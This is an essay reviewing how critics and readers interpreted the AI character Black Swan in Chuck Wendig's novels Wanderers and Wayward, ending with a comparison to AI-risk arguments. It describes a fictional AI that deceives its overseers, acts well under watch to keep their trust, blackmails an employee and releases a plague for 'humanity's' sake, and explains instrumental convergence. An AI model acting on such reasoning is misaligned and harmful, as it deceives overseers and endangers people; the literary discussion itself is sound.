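Most reviewers don't read the novel as a story about AI risk. The critics who reviewed *Wanderers* in 2019 wrote about American politics, fear and how people behave in a disaster, and few gave Black Swan more than a sentence or two. Reviewers of the sequel and ordinary readers give it more attention, but they disagree about what is wrong with it and even about whether it is the villain.

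### A book about America

The Stranger's reviewer mentions Black Swan once, as something Benji uses to find out what is happening, and concludes that *Wanderers* is mostly "a book about America right now". Iglesias, reviewing the novel for NPR, doesn't mention Black Swan. He puts science at the core of the story and finds it uncomfortably plausible because the scientists' discussions draw on real events. But he leaves Benji out when he lists the people whose paths collide, and he spends a long paragraph on the white supremacists.

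Pratt, in Locus magazine, calls Black Swan "deeply creepy and enigmatic". Publishers Weekly's reviewer notes that Benji has questions about Black Swan's "nature and agenda", and says the twists raise issues of faith and free will. The last point may well be about Black Swan, but the reviewer doesn't elaborate.

Of the 2019 critics, the one at Kirkus Reviews came closest to reading the novel as a story about AI risk. That reviewer found the AI "wickedly terrifying" and treated the book as the next step after *Zer0es*, which has a hostile AI, and *Invasive* (2016). The reviewer linked the three books by the awful things humanity can do with its current technology and its "terrible will". The will is still human in this reading, and the review ends by describing a story about survival.

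Brown's *On the Road Again* describes Black Swan as "looming over everything" but says the book is "really about us". Brown is interested in Benji, who lies with good intentions and believes for much of the book that a lot of pain now is worth it if it means less later. When he faces that future, he has to ask whether one achieved through bloodshed and suffering is better than none. Brown thinks Benji might say yes, Shana might say no, and Black Swan "might not deign to respond".

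The question is a good one, but it is odd to leave it unanswered for Black Swan, which answered it by releasing White Mask. Brown could hardly reveal that in a review published the day the novel came out. Brown also holds that all the characters' answers would be valid, which is too generous to Black Swan because its answer killed billions of people.

### Did the critics keep quiet to protect the ending?

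Reviewers had good reason not to reveal Black Swan's guilt, because the reader learns of it only at the very end. In Sci-Fi Bulletin's *Review: Wanderers* (2019), Paul Simpson declines to discuss the plot because Wendig's shocks lose their effect once a reviewer has told people to watch for them. *#Review: WANDERERS* (2019) promises to avoid most spoilers and never mentions an AI. SFBook's *Wanderers, a novel by Chuck Wendig* reveals only that Black Swan has "some mysterious connection to events".

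Avoiding spoilers explains why critics left things out, but not some of the claims they made. Kinsella (2019), in *WANDERERS by Chuck Wendig (Book Review)*, contrasts the novel with *The Stand*, where supernatural powers fight over humanity. In *Wanderers*, she writes, there is only the good and evil within people and the society they have made. Simpson draws the same contrast. Neither reviewer needed to make this claim to protect the ending, and it is hard to reconcile with a plot in which a machine has decided who will live. They could reply that people built the machine, but neither makes that argument.

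The reviews of the sequel, *Wayward*, offer a rough test of whether earlier reviewers kept quiet about Black Swan mainly to avoid spoilers. If they did, Black Swan should dominate the later reviews, because its role was no longer a secret by November 2022. Booklist's reviewer opened by saying that an AI had unleashed a deadly fungus on the world. Black Swan does get more space in these reviews, but Library Journal's reviewer still thought that most of the terror came from the humans, and Publishers Weekly's objected chiefly to the political satire around Ed Creel. The test is imperfect because Black Swan acts more openly in the sequel and would attract more comment anyway. Still, it suggests that many critics found the politics more pressing.

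COVID-19 also made the pandemic in both books hard for reviewers to ignore. Brown had read *Wanderers* in two sittings but needed a couple of weeks for *Wayward* because of the stress of the real pandemic. On The StoryGraph, *A review by gingertonks* lists AI among the themes of *Wanderers*, next to extremism and found family, but the reviewer is amazed that Wendig wrote the book before 2020. ChatGPT, which might have drawn critics' attention to the AI, had not yet been released when *Wayward* came out.

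Writer Dan, who reviewed the novel for Elitist Book Reviews in 2019, saw it as an AI story as soon as Black Swan appeared on page 24, and disliked it for that. He thought, "You have to be kidding me." He believed that anyone familiar with artificial intelligences in fiction would know what they always think about humanity, and so would know the ending. After reading nearly 800 pages, he found that he was right. He complains that the plot is worn out but doesn't ask whether the danger is real. He also doesn't discuss Black Swan's claim to be saving the species, which makes it unusual among murderous computers.

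### The Zeroth Law

Fans on TV Tropes file Black Swan under "Zeroth Law Rebellion", their name for a plot in which a machine turns on people for the sake of humanity.

The term comes from Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer whose robots obey Three Laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with the first two laws. In 1985, Asimov added a Zeroth Law that outranks the other three, according to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Law of Robotics*. It repeats the First Law with "humanity" in place of "a human being".

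This small change removes most of the protection. The Three Laws forbid a robot to kill someone even if it expects good to come of it, but adding the Zeroth Law lets it kill if it has concluded that humanity is in danger. No one can order it to stop, because obedience ranks lower. People's safety then depends on the robot's judgement about the future of the species, which is much harder to check than whether a person is bleeding.

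Black Swan reasons in much this way. It foresees extinction, treats doing nothing as allowing it, and gives little weight to individual lives. But nobody in the story is known to have given Black Swan such a law; the government ordered a system to detect outbreaks. The Zeroth Law also forbids harming humanity, which killing nearly everyone would seem to do. Black Swan obeys the law only if "humanity" means the survival of the species rather than the people now alive. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction points out that many of Asimov's own plots depend on quibbles like this, such as what counts as "human".

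TV Tropes doesn't take Black Swan at its word either. It also has a "Benevolent A.I." entry, which says that Black Swan ultimately isn't benevolent.

### "Black Swan is us"

Brown offers a different reading in *A Cathartic SF Thriller*, a 2022 review of *Wayward*. It rests on the computing saying "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that a program fed bad data will produce bad results. Brown argues that AI is "what we make it", not a neutral stream of data. Messy and overly enthusiastic humans built Black Swan under capitalism, and their faults went into it along with their skills. Brown concludes that "Black Swan is us" after going through the cast, from Creel and his fascists to the scientists who thought themselves gods of creation.

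This reading is about AI, and it is better than those in the 2019 reviews. It explains why Black Swan lies and wants to be worshipped, since a machine could have learned both from human records. It also counters Sadie's belief that human involvement would keep Black Swan safe.

It is less convincing as an explanation of White Mask. Most of the people on Brown's list had no part in making Black Swan, and Benji refused when asked to help. More importantly, bad data isn't obviously the problem. Black Swan's forecast of environmental collapse might have been accurate, and responding with a plague would still have been monstrous. Many people who worry about AI risk fear this kind of machine, one that understands the world very well and does something terrible with that knowledge. Cleaner data would do little to prevent that.

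Frame also read *Wayward* as a book about AI, and was disappointed. He found the Black Swan plot the more interesting of the two main threads, and reminiscent of *Frankenstein*. But he thought the computer's emotional breakdown was a missed opportunity to address the dilemmas that real AI is starting to pose. Booklist's description of Black Swan as increasingly unhinged supports his criticism, since a mad computer is frightening for much the same reasons as a mad person.

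### Saviour or destroyer

Reviews of *Wayward* on LibraryThing, a book cataloguing and review site, can give very different impressions of Black Swan. One reader says that it kept the sleepwalkers safe in Ouray. Another calls the novel a survival tale against the AI that succeeded in decimating the human race. A third says that Black Swan wiped out most of civilisation to save the earth from humans, but Black Swan says it was saving humanity.

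Readers disagree partly because they differ in how much of the plot they know or want to reveal. The LibraryThing reader who says Black Swan keeps people safe had not read *Wanderers*, and sums it up in nearly the same words as Library Journal's review. Kirkus Reviews' critic, reviewing *Wayward*, likewise recaps the first book as a plague from which a powerful AI saved a relative handful, without saying where the plague came from. These summaries aren't false, but they leave out that Black Swan started the plague.

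Only one of these LibraryThing readers draws a general lesson about AI. This reader thinks Wendig is discussing its "inherent dangers" and takes the moral to be that anything that seems too good to be true probably is. The moral fits Black Swan, which offered early warnings for everyone and then a cure for a chosen few. The StoryGraph reader luckykosmos wondered whether the ending came from ecofascism or from a badly optimised machine, which is closer to how AI safety researchers talk than anything the professional critics wrote.

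AI safety researchers seem to have taken little notice of the book. A few searches in December 2026 found no academic article on *Wanderers* and no discussion of it on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people who work on AI safety often write, though so few searches could easily have missed a passing mention. This is a little surprising, because both communities like fiction. The EA Forum's *Existential risk fiction* page collects posts on stories about threats to human survival, including *Terminator* and *Don't Look Up*, and one member has posted thirteen ideas for new films and series. The novel's sequel, *Wayward*, even quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong.

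### How well the AI-risk reading fits

No critic mentioned here compares the plot in any detail with the arguments people make about real AI. The best known is that a capable machine can be dangerous without hating anyone. Whatever large aim it has, it will usually do better if nobody can switch it off and it controls more resources, so it has a reason to seek both and to hide what it is doing from people who would object. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

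*Wanderers* follows the AI risk argument closely for most of its length. If Black Swan had told Sadie what it intended, Benex-Voyager would presumably have shut it down, so its secrecy follows from the plan and doesn't require malice. The successes that Sadie recites to Benji may also be genuine. A machine with a hidden project has every reason to do its official job very well, because that keeps its access and its handlers' trust. Its good behaviour in front of overseers is therefore weak evidence of what it does elsewhere. The book also shows convincingly how a computer without hands can get things done, by finding someone who works in the right building and frightening him.

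In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug, Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. In the novel, Black Swan's owners give it a task, but it takes over governing on its own initiative. Only the worshippers in Ouray hand over anything willingly, after most of the world has died.

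The novel fits a story about AI risk less well where the plot depends on a message from the future. It is realistic that Black Swan would lie, but not that this lie would work. An engineer would suspect a fault if a forecasting system claimed to be hearing from its future self, yet Sadie and Benji, a trained investigator, both believe Black Swan.

Frame calls the engineering of the nanobots "shonky" and close to magical. Ben, a reader who commented at Elitist Book Reviews, asked where the walkers got the energy to walk so far without eating or drinking. Walking burns very roughly 100 kilocalories a mile, so 2,000 miles would use up about 57 pounds of body fat. The walkers would also need energy to stay alive during the walk and through five years of hibernation.

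All of this is part of the rescue, however. To cause the pandemic, Black Swan needed only a dangerous fungus and an employee it could blackmail. If a reader finds the nanobots ridiculous and ignores them, the novel is still about a machine that causes a pandemic.
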